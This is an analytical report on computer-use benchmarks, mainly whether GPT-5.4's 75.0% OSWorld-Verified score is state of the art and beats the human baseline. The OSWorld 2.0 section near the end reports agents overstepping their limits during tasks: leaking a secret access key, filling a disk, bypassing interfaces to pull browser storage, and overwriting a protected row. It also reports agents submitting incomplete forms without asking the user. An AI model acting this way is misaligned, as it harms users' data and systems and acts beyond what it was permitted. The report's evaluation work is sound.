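If GPT-5.4 varies about as much as Agent S3, a second run could easily erase its one-point lead over GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models probably attempted the same tasks, so the best way to compare them would be to count the tasks that only one of them passed. OpenAI hasn't published task-by-task results, but as an illustration, GPT-5.4 would be four tasks ahead if it passed 22 tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex failed and failed 18 that GPT-5.3-Codex passed. If each of those 40 tasks were equally likely to go to either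 model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 64% of the time.

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 is too large to be explained by chance. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 21 to 35 points. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is much less certain. The lead is 2.3 points, or about eight tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points under the same assumption. Each company also used its own harness, which the standard error doesn't account for.

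### What does an agentic framework add?

In July 2025, frameworks led the official leaderboard by a wide margin. According to XLANG Lab, they scored 45% to 61%, while the leading general models scored 35% to 44% and specialized models 25% to 40%. With 100 steps, o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, another Simular framework. A model like o3 could plan a task but often couldn't click the right button, so adding a second model to find the button helped a lot.

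Newer models need less help from agent frameworks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained almost nothing from two of them. It scored 66.3% in Anthropic's own test, an average of 66.0% in Agent S3, and 67.1% in UiPath's Screen Agent, which doesn't use code.

Simular reached 72.6% in December 2025 by having its agent make ten attempts at each task and then selecting one. In an earlier version that used only GPT-5, going from one attempt to ten raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, and the virtual machine has to be reset after each. An agent can't undo an email it has sent to a customer, although a company could let it rehearse on a copy of its system.

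Other frameworks have improved on the same models without multiple attempts. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent reached 74.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, and VLAA-GUI, from a lab at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reached 76.3% in April. Like Agent S3, both give the agent a separate way to run code, so that feature alone can't explain the difference.

A framework's score shows developers what they can achieve by adding software around a model, while a single model's score gives a better idea of what the model can do without that software. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% as a single model working from screenshots, which is more impressive than the same score from a system that made ten attempts or had its own coding tool. A framework built around GPT-5.4 might have scored higher.

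### Was GPT-5.4 "state of the art" on 5 March?

OpenAI called the 75.0% "state-of-the-art" without saying which kinds of system it was comparing. The claim was correct among general models, where the highest score from another company was 72.7%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.4 also narrowly beat every framework on the official leaderboard. The closest was HIPPO Agent, whose 74.5%, dated eight days before the launch, was half a point lower, or about two tasks. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with 63.3%. That makes GPT-5.4's lead over single models almost 12 points, but only because the leaderboard had no entries for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 by themselves.

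If every published result counts, OpenAI's claim was wrong. The AGI Company had reported 76.26% for OSAgent in October 2025, which was 1.26 points, or about five tasks, higher than GPT-5.4. Steel.dev says OSAgent learned by trial and reward in environments that included OSWorld's own virtual machines. Even if the training didn't include the test tasks, it could improve OSAgent's benchmark score more than its performance on an unfamiliar computer.

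OSAgent is a specialized agent, so its score doesn't contradict the narrower claim that GPT-5.4 was the best general model. But more than four months earlier, OSAgent had already passed 75%. The margin is so small that the order could change if someone ran both again.

### Scores since March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI describes the same test conditions for both of its models, so the gain of 3.7 points, or about 13 tasks, is easier to interpret than a difference between models from different companies.

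| Date | System | Type | Step budget | OSWorld-Verified score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialized model | 100 | 80.4% | Official |
| Apr. 2026 | GPT-5.5 | General model | – | 78.7% | Developer |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | 100 | 83.6% | Official |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 100 | 83.4% | Developer |
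| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | General models | 100 | 85.0% | Developer |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | 100 | 90.2% | Official |
| Aug. 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General model | 100 | 83.4% | Official |
| Aug. 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General model | 100 | 86.0% | Official |
| Aug. 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | General model | – | 86.1% | Developer |
| Sept. 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | General model | – | 82.0% | Developer |

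The OSWorld team put the top score at about 83.5% in June, close to Pointer Agent's 83.6%. By 7 August, GPT-5.4's 75.0% would have ranked twelfth on the official leaderboard, below entries such as MiniMax M3, a Chinese general model that scored 75.2% in June. In September, the electronics company Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model that anyone can download and run. Many developers therefore offered GPT-5.4's level of performance on this test within about six months.

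Scores became harder to compare between companies in the same period because Anthropic changed its harness. It fixed a tool for zooming in on the screen and let the model produce up to 128,000 tokens per turn. R&D World (2026), which listed the main models side by side in June, warned that these changes affect comparisons of OSWorld scores.

The effect was about as large as the difference between successive model generations. Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.6% in Anthropic's April report and 85.4% in the new harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its official run in March and 78.5% when Anthropic retested it in June. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points, less than either increase, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the model.

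These retests also weaken the case that GPT-5.4 was better than Claude Opus 4.6 in March. If Opus 4.6 had gained as much from the revised harness as Sonnet 4.6 did, it would have scored about 79%, above GPT-5.4's 75.0%. OpenAI had improved its image handling just before the launch, whereas Anthropic's improvements came later. The two scores reflect what each company had working by early March and are a poor guide to which model was more capable.

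A buyer could avoid much of this difficulty by running both models in one harness with the same screen size, step budget and tasks. That harness might still suit one model better than the other, so the buyer could also test each model in its maker's recommended harness to see whether the ranking changes.

OpenAI has since moved to OSWorld 2.0 for its headline results. Its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include a score of 72.6% on part of the new benchmark and no score on OSWorld-Verified. The new tasks are much longer, and the 72.6% includes partial credit for unfinished work, so a score below GPT-5.4's 75.0% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, but Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading, so the two newer models' scores aren't directly comparable.

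## Does 75.0% mean the model uses a computer better than people do?

GPT-5.4's 75.0% doesn't show that the model uses a computer better than people do. The score is higher than the 72.36% that computer science students scored in the original OSWorld study, but the students were new to the software and took an older version of the test, and the gap is only nine or ten tasks.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described the result as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". In a footnote, it cites the 2024 study for the human figure, and it reported no human test of its own.

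### Who set the human baseline?

Xie and colleagues timed computer science students on the tasks and recorded whether their results were correct. The students had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs. The median time was 112 seconds, but a significant number of tasks took 900 seconds or more.

The researchers also used the same procedure on 100 tasks from WebArena, an older test of web browsing. People completed 88% of those, with a median time of 35 seconds. The lower human score on OSWorld is therefore probably due more to harder or less clearly worded tasks than to careless participants.

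The students did about equally well in every category:

| Category | Tasks | Success rate | Tasks passed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 75.00% | 18 |
| Office programs (LibreOffice) | 117 | 71.79% | 84 |
| Everyday programs (Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird) | 78 | 70.51% | 55 |
| Professional programs (VS Code, GIMP) | 49 | 73.47% | 36 |
| Several applications | 101 | 73.27% | 74 |
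| All tasks | 369 | 72.36% | 267 |

The description of the study doesn't include the number of students or how many tried each task. Multiplying each category's success rate by its number of tasks gives a whole number every time, and these add up to 267 of the 369 tasks. We would expect this if the researchers recorded a single pass or fail for each task. If three students had tried each one, some of the totals would probably have included thirds.

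Each task has only one human result, so the human figure depends a lot on which student got which task. A student who had used a similar image editor might pass a GIMP task that most of the others would fail. The figure also doesn't measure how much the students differed, and some may have been well above 75%.

The students completed 85% of the tasks that took up to a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes and 50% of those that took longer. This is weak evidence about how people handle long tasks, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the time people needed, so an easy task could count as "hard" if a student got lost in the menus.

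### Two versions of the test

The students worked on the original tasks, while GPT-5.4 was tested on the version that XLANG Lab repaired in July 2025 and has edited since. When XLANG Lab released the repaired version, it reran many agents but reported no new test of people. It took its human figure of about 72% from the original study. Researchers were still using that figure more than a year later. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) cites it as the human baseline, as does *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast agents work.

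Many of the repairs would make no difference to the students' score. A CAPTCHA added to a website in 2025, for example, wouldn't have affected a student who used the site in 2024. But other faults were in the test from the start. One task asked for two data files to be joined without specifying what to do with the second file's header row, and XLANG Lab decided that the checker had to accept every reasonable answer. Checkers had also rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the reference but gave the same result. A student could have failed such tasks in 2024 with work that would pass today.

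If the repairs had turned ten of the students' 102 failures into passes, the students would have scored 75.1%, enough to close the gap with GPT-5.4. Dong and colleagues' later audit suggests this is plausible. Even after the repairs, checkers had rejected correct work in 14% of the agent failures it covered. The faults XLANG Lab had already fixed could have lowered only the students' score, though those that remain can lower both.

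The size of the effect is still a guess. Xie and colleagues were already fixing faulty tasks while they ran the human study, so the students may not have faced some of the worst ones. Some later edits also made tasks stricter, for example by ruling out extensions and other workarounds.

The two scores may not cover the same number of tasks. The students' score covers all 369, but testers may leave out the eight that need Google Drive. Without those eight, the students' score would be between 71.7% (if they had passed all eight) and 74.0% (if they had failed all eight).

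### Newcomers, experts and everyone else

Xie and colleagues described 72.36% as the performance of people "not familiar with the software". Someone who edits spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks, but nobody measured how much better.

Two later projects show that people can score well above 72% with preparation. For OSWorld-Human, a 2025 study of agents' efficiency, Abhyankar and colleagues had two graduate students work out the steps for every task. The final versions passed the checkers on all 369 tasks. The students could look up solutions and compare their steps with the benchmark's own reference files, so this isn't a fair test score. It does show that a person who knows what to do, and what the checker expects, can pass every task.

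The other project, *Work2Skill* (2026), used the repaired tasks. It turns recordings of people at work into written instructions for agents. *Work2Skill* collected successful human demonstrations of 286 OSWorld-Verified tasks, or 77.5% of the full set, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 75.0%. But the demonstrators checked their own results before finishing, and the researchers left out impossible tasks and discarded failed recordings. The demonstrations show that people can do at least 286 of the tasks, but they don't measure how often people would succeed on a first attempt.

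Human scores on other benchmarks also depend heavily on the tasks and the conditions. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of agents on business software, people who were new to the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones. *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of long web searches, treats human performance as close to perfect because people wrote and checked all the answers. But when five new participants had 12 minutes per task, they scored between 1% and 47%.

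The OSWorld students may also have been better with computers than most people. A computer science student probably knows how to open a terminal or change a setting in VS Code, which many office workers have never done. So although the 72% baseline may be too low for experienced users, a random sample of adults might well score below it, in which case GPT-5.4's advantage over the average person would be larger than 2.6 points.

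### A lead of nine or ten tasks

Even if the tasks had been identical, a lead of 2.6 points would be too small to show that the model uses a computer better than people do, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.3 points.

As with GPT-5.3-Codex, a task-by-task comparison would be more informative. If GPT-5.4 passed every task that the students passed, plus ten more, the lead would be unlikely to be luck. If each side passed dozens of tasks that the other failed, a lead of ten could easily be luck. Without the model's results for individual tasks, we can't tell which is the case.

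GPT-5.4 seems more likely to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, because people and models tend to find different things difficult. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that people were better at tasks such as removing all the highlighting from a document, while agents did relatively well at tasks that a command could do, such as force-quitting a program. Newer agents are much better with a mouse, but this pattern may well persist. GPT-5.4 could be well ahead of the students in the terminal and behind them in LibreOffice and still score 75.0% overall. OpenAI did not break down the score by application.

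### How many of the students' failures were really mistakes?

Xie and colleagues noticed that people often made careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying and pasting or editing many spreadsheet cells. Software has an advantage in such work, and a fair comparison should count it.

Other failures are harder to blame on the students. One instruction was to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where Bluetooth was unavailable. A person could reasonably decide there was nothing to do or that the task was impossible. In some GIMP tasks, it was unclear whether to resize the whole image or only one layer. At work, a person would ask a colleague what they meant, but in the test both people and agents have to guess.

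An agent may have an advantage at this kind of guessing. Companies that build agents run OSWorld repeatedly and can study the failures, so they can learn what results its checkers usually accept, even if they never train a model on the test tasks. The students had not seen the tasks before. There is no evidence that this affected GPT-5.4's score, but Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the tasks are invalid, so knowing what the checkers usually accept could add a few points.

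### The case for OpenAI's claim

OpenAI's comparison was a normal one to make. The 72.36% figure is the benchmark's own human baseline, OpenAI stated its source, and companies and researchers had been measuring agents against it for two years. Taken literally, the claim is also correct, because 75.0% is higher than 72.36%.

The students are also a reasonable stand-in for many of the people who might use an agent. Someone who crops a photograph once a year is a newcomer to GIMP, and most office workers would be newcomers to LibreOffice. They need to know whether the agent would do better than they would on a first attempt, so newcomers are the right comparison. Experts are a more useful comparison for a company considering giving an agent work that its staff already do every day.

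In March, GPT-5.4 was only roughly level with the students, but Aggarwal and colleagues list reported scores of 78.7% to 86.1% for four later models. For the students to match 86%, the repairs would have to turn about 50 of their 102 failures into passes. That is very unlikely, so by the summer of 2026 the best agents were almost certainly more successful on these tasks than the people in the study.

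### What would a better human test need?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, sets a higher standard than the OSWorld study. It recommends testing a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who reflect the wider population, and giving them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system.

For OSWorld-Verified, this would mean having several people attempt each task in one fixed version of the repaired set. It would also help to test a separate group of regular LibreOffice and GIMP users. The researchers should publish every result so that anyone can compare people and models on individual tasks.

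Such a test wouldn't have to take very long. The 286 recordings in *Work2Skill* add up to about 6.4 hours. Newcomers would be slower and would sometimes get stuck, but testing five per task would probably still take no more than a few hundred hours, far less than the 1,800 hours spent building the benchmark.

### How many steps does the work take?

A success rate doesn't measure how much time or effort a task takes. If an agent needs 20 minutes for something a person does in one, many people would rather do it themselves. Abhyankar and colleagues studied agents' efficiency in 2025, but the agents they tested are now several generations old.

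OSWorld-Human turns the forum answers and tutorials behind the tasks into lists of steps. It allows keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoids scripts, which an ordinary user wouldn't write. The average GIMP task takes 2.8 steps and the average spreadsheet task 13.2. Counting all the actions possible from one screenshot as a single step cuts the spreadsheet average to 4.5.

Their estimate that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary isn't a simple count. It comes from an efficiency score that the researchers calculated in two stages. For each completed task, they divided the person's steps by the agent's, so an agent that took 12 steps over a six-step task got 0.5. A failed task got 0. They then averaged these results over all the tasks and multiplied the average by

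1 − (average steps in failed attempts ÷ step budget).

The most efficient agent, Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% and an efficiency score of 15.6%, a ratio of 2.7. With grouped actions, the efficiency score was 9.6% and the ratio 4.3. The efficiency scores include a penalty for steps wasted on failed tasks, so both ratios reflect it too. If Agent S2's failed attempts had used half of its step budget on average, its efficiency score before the penalty would have been 31.2% and the first ratio only 1.3.

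The comparison also uses the shortest sequence of actions the researchers could find, which few people would follow on a first attempt. The demonstrators in *Work2Skill* averaged 34.6 recorded actions per task. The two projects covered different tasks and counted actions differently, but people clearly take unnecessary steps too.

Agents could get stuck in ways that a person wouldn't. An agent called GTA1, for example, had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. One of its models correctly planned to click on the list of search engines, but a second model, which had to locate the list on the screen, kept choosing a spot near the browser's tabs. The agent wasted 72 of its 100 steps in such loops and failed the task. A single loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

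### Why were the agents so slow?

Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 and GTA1 on 39 tasks. Most of the delay came from calls to large models, which planned each step and then judged the plans or reviewed the results. Depending on the application, these calls took 76% to 96% of the time for Agent S2 and 91% to 96% for GTA1. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took about 3% of the time for Agent S2 and 1% for GTA1.

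Long tasks made the problem worse, because the agents sent the history of their earlier steps with every request. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. When the task was to create a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 succeeded after 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 took almost twice as long, partly because it generated several plans at every step and had another model choose between them.

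GPT-5.4 wasn't part of this study. It avoids some of the delay because it can send several actions in one batch and doesn't need a second model to find the buttons. But OpenAI didn't publish how long the model took on OSWorld-Verified, so there is no direct comparison with the students' 112 seconds.

### Are agents still slower than people?

Newer agents have largely caught up on short tasks. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues timed many of them on 50 tasks they chose to represent a pool of 295 from OSWorld. They ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and started timing when the agent received its instructions. In the table, "low", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons.

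| People or agent | Tasks | Success rate or score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the original study | 369 | 72.4% | Median 112 s |
| Demonstrators in *Work2Skill* | 286, successes only | – | Mean 80 s |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 50 | 87.6% | Mean 86 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 50 | 90.8% | Mean 90 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 50 | 81.6% | Mean 108 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 50 | 91.6% | Mean 127 s |
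| Kimi K3 (max) | 50 | 89.6% | Mean 444 s |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The students' mean was probably well above their median of 112 seconds, because a few very slow attempts can raise a mean a lot but hardly affect a median. The agents also had a different selection of tasks. Even so, the fastest agents seem to have been quicker than the 2024 newcomers and about as quick as the *Work2Skill* demonstrators.

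GPT-6 Astra and the demonstrators took similar amounts of time per task, but the model used fewer actions and took longer over each one. It averaged 19 actions per task, or one every 4.7 seconds, while the demonstrators averaged almost 35, or one every 2.3 seconds. Waiting for the computer accounted for only about 13 of the model's 90 seconds per task, so most of the delay still comes from the model and the software around it.

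Batching several actions into one response saves a lot of this time. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra at its xhigh setting to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. A faster connection to the desktop increased the average time at the low setting from 90 to 99 seconds, because screenshots sometimes arrived before a program had finished responding. In one case, the model opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and took almost six seconds to request another.

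## Does the result hold for websites and for longer work?

GPT-5.4 also did well on websites, completing 67.3% of the tasks in one browser test and 92.8% in another. The evidence on longer work is less encouraging. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best model in the first results completed about a fifth of them, even though it was newer than GPT-5.4 and had a higher OSWorld-Verified score.

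### Two browser tests

WebArena-Verified is a repaired version of WebArena, an older web test. It has 812 tasks on copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. An agent might have to find the shop's best-selling product or post a comment in the right forum. The tester hosts the copies and nobody else can change them, so every agent gets the same pages, and a script can check the agent's answer or the changes it made.

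OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of these tasks, using both the DOM and screenshots, and that GPT-5.2 completed 65.4%.

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding a flight or filtering a shop's products. Live sites are more realistic, but their owners redesign them. A script also can't easily check what happened on someone else's server, so a person or an AI model reviews the agent's screenshots and actions and decides whether it completed the task. The benchmark's own AI judge agrees with people about 85% of the time, so judging errors can matter a lot when scores approach 100%.

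GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on this test using only screenshots. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement who or what judged the runs. Neither 92.8% nor the 70.9% OpenAI gave for comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or left out tasks whose websites had changed.

The 70.9% score is from Agent Mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Agent Mode is a finished product with its own harness and safety checks, so the gap of almost 22 points doesn't show how much the model itself improved. OpenAI gave no Online-Mind2Web score for GPT-5.2.

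Newer models have done worse on another set of live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks and GPT-5.5, the next-best model, completed 68%. These tasks involve filling in forms, handling downloaded files and combining information from several pages. Browser Use ran the models in its own software, which may not suit them equally well. But GPT-5.5 is the successor to GPT-5.4, so its lower score suggests that the 92.8% is partly due to easier tasks or a more lenient judge.

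### Why was the gain over GPT-5.2 so small?

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 by 1.9 points on WebArena-Verified, a web test, and by 27.7 points on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop test. It failed about 5% fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 on the web test and fewer than half as many on the desktop test.

The smaller gain could be due to chance. If OpenAI ran all 812 tasks once, 1.9 points is about 15 tasks, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.3 points. That gives a 95% range from roughly 3 points worse to 6 points better. Even the top of that range is far below the 27.7-point gain on OSWorld-Verified, so the difference between the tests still needs an explanation.

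Access to the DOM may remove much of the need for grounding. If GPT-5.2 planned well but often clicked in the wrong place, it would do well on websites with the DOM and badly on a desktop with only screenshots. More accurate clicking would then add many points on OSWorld-Verified and very few on WebArena-Verified.

Two results offer some indirect support for this. In the original OSWorld study, the best agent with an accessibility tree scored about twice as high as agents with only screenshots. GPT-5.3-Codex's score also rose by more than nine points when OpenAI corrected it using full-size screenshots, which shows how much a desktop result can depend on seeing the screen clearly.

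But the tests differ in other ways. The web tasks that GPT-5.2 failed may have been hard for reasons that better clicking can't fix, such as needing to compare records across many pages. OpenAI may also have concentrated its new training on desktop programs. The high score on Online-Mind2Web shows that GPT-5.4 can operate websites from screenshots alone, but without a GPT-5.2 score we can't tell whether that ability improved.

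A tester could check whether grounding explains GPT-5.4's lead by running both models on WebArena-Verified with the DOM alone, with screenshots alone and with both. If it does, the lead should be much larger with screenshots alone. Giving both models the accessibility tree in OSWorld-Verified should also shrink the lead there.

### Thirty thousand property portals

OpenAI's launch announcement also quotes a customer that tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts 100% of the time. Earlier computer-use models succeeded about 73% to 79% of the time. Sessions with GPT-5.4 were about three times as fast and used about 70% fewer tokens.

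This is a large test on real websites, and the gain is bigger than on WebArena-Verified. But the test is narrow, because these sites tend to be used for the same few tasks, such as looking up a property or a bill. OpenAI chose the quotation, which leaves out what the agent had to do and how the customer judged success.

The 100% figure is less remarkable than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, the model would fail three times in a row on only about 4 of 30,000 portals (0.05³ × 30,000). By the same calculation, an older model with a 76% success rate would reach 98.6% within three attempts. Real failures aren't independent, since a page that confuses a model once is likely to confuse it again, but retries still help any model that fails partly by chance.

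Retries help only if the company can tell that an attempt has failed and can safely repeat it. For example, it can safely look up a tax bill again, but not pay it again.

### What does OSWorld 2.0 add?

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, argues that scores above 80% on OSWorld-Verified overstate progress, because its tasks are short and rarely involve more than one or two programs. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, including editing a video, applying for a visa, and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. About 70% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark.

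The researchers tried to create long tasks whose parts depend on one another, rather than strings of unrelated chores. They built 31 websites to stand in for email, banking, team chat and other services, and filled them with consistent records. In some tasks, a message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. The agent can also question a simulated user, played by an AI model that is given only certain facts.

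A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. The researchers also interviewed professionals who did such work, which produced good tasks but was too expensive to do often. The benchmark therefore imitates professional work carefully, but the people who wrote it mostly weren't professionals in those fields. Two annotators independently completed each task to make sure it was possible, and the researchers ran several agents to find loopholes in the scoring.

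Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, each worth part of the score. Scripts evaluate most of them by examining files or the state of a website. An AI model judges things that are hard to check by script, such as whether an email suits its purpose, but these judgments account for only 11.5% of the total score.

The checkpoints produce two scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit per task, including unfinished tasks. Epoch AI charts binary accuracy, while Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score because it separates them better. Binary accuracy matters more to a company that wants to hand over a whole job. The partial score may be more useful to someone who plans to finish the work by hand, though it doesn't measure how long the remaining work would take.

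### A fifth of the tasks completed

XLANG Lab gave each model up to 500 steps per task, where a step is one turn in which the agent gets a screenshot and acts. These are the results at each model's highest reasoning setting, except for Qwen 3.7-Plus, which ran without extended reasoning:

| Model | Actions per step | Completed in full | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
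| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 |
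| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 mainly because it completed more tasks. Excluding completed tasks, their average partial scores were similar, at about 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5.

These differences are also uncertain because there are only 108 tasks. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about eight tasks, or 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 5 points.

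Raising the step limit barely helped GPT-5.5. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the model's partial score as 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.5% with 300 or 500. It completed about 13% of tasks at all three limits. It used only 95 steps on average, so it usually stopped well before the limit, with the work incomplete or wrong. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, rose from 20.3% to 49.1% over the same range.

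Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8, $185 for Opus 4.7 with batched actions and $196 for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out the cost of checking which tasks the agent got right.

The models did worst on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models that XLANG Lab plotted completed any longer task.

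Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. In one of these tasks, the agent has to book a hotel room while a promotional pop-up moves around the page. A person closes the pop-up without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button was a few seconds earlier.

### Losing track of an expense claim

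Clicking was seldom the problem. In one task, the user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim for a work trip. The agent has to read the company's guidelines on account codes and which documents to upload, then find the receipts in an email account and match them to charges at a bank. The claim form requires employee details that the user hasn't supplied, but they are in an earlier expense report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

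Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence from different websites, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost exact details about daily allowances and attachments. A person would probably have written these down. XLANG Lab thinks the details were lost because agents often keep them only in their reasoning, which the harness or model compresses as a task goes on.

Agents also submitted the claim without properly checking it. They could read the rules on account codes and compare the bank charges, yet still send a form with wrong fields or missing documents. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, less than 7% of the models' activity went to recovering from errors and fixing them.

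Missed updates did more damage in a purchase-order task. While the agent is reading another request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one manager's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

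That mistake fits GPT-5.5's general approach. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct requests to other software, compared with 37% for Opus 4.7. This approach is quick, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 needed so few steps. But it can go wrong when the rules are visible only in the program's windows, or when the result has to remain editable in a particular program.

The agents also often guessed. In the visa application, some of the weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for missing financial documents. A confirmation policy wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the user might approve the final submission without knowing that anything was missing.

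Agents also caused harm unrelated to the checkpoints. One uploaded a programming project along with a secret access key. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. XLANG Lab reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for example by extracting data from a browser's internal storage.

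OpenAI has since worked on some of these weaknesses. In September, it gave GPT-6 Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long Codex sessions and search earlier parts of them. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, 2026), published in October, describes turning the work of a contract-software firm into training tasks. The goals include teaching models to understand a company's business rules and to check that finished work meets the original requirements.

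### How would GPT-5.4 do on long tasks?

XLANG Lab tested seven models, but not GPT-5.4. Neither Yutori's September list nor Steel.dev's late November list has a score for it. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when the benchmark came out.

GPT-5.5's 13.0% is the most useful substitute for a GPT-5.4 score. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and the newer model scored 3.7 points higher on OSWorld-Verified, so GPT-5.4 would probably have completed about as many of the long tasks or somewhat fewer.

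Among models at about GPT-5.4's level, the OSWorld-Verified score alone would be a poor basis for predicting which will do better on longer tasks. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.4, but completed only 4.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower official OSWorld-Verified score, 72.1%, but completed 8.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and its partial score there was nearly twice MiniMax M3's.

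Some results OpenAI published on GPT-5.4's memory suggest it would have had trouble with longer work, because it can accept a million tokens but not use them all reliably. In a test called Graphwalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points and has to trace routes through them. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% when the input was up to 128,000 tokens long and 21.4% when it was between 256,000 and one million.

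A long computer task can reach that range. At 1,566 tokens for a 1440 × 900 screenshot, 318 screenshots come to about 498,000 tokens. An agent that batches its actions as well as GPT-5.5 did would need only about 95 screenshots, or 149,000 tokens. The harness can also discard old screenshots, but it then has to preserve the information the model got from them.

Other launch results were more encouraging. In GDPval, models produce finished work from 44 occupations, such as sales presentations and accounting spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. It also completed 54.6% of the tasks in Toolathlon, which includes jobs such as collecting students' assignments from emails, grading them and recording the marks.

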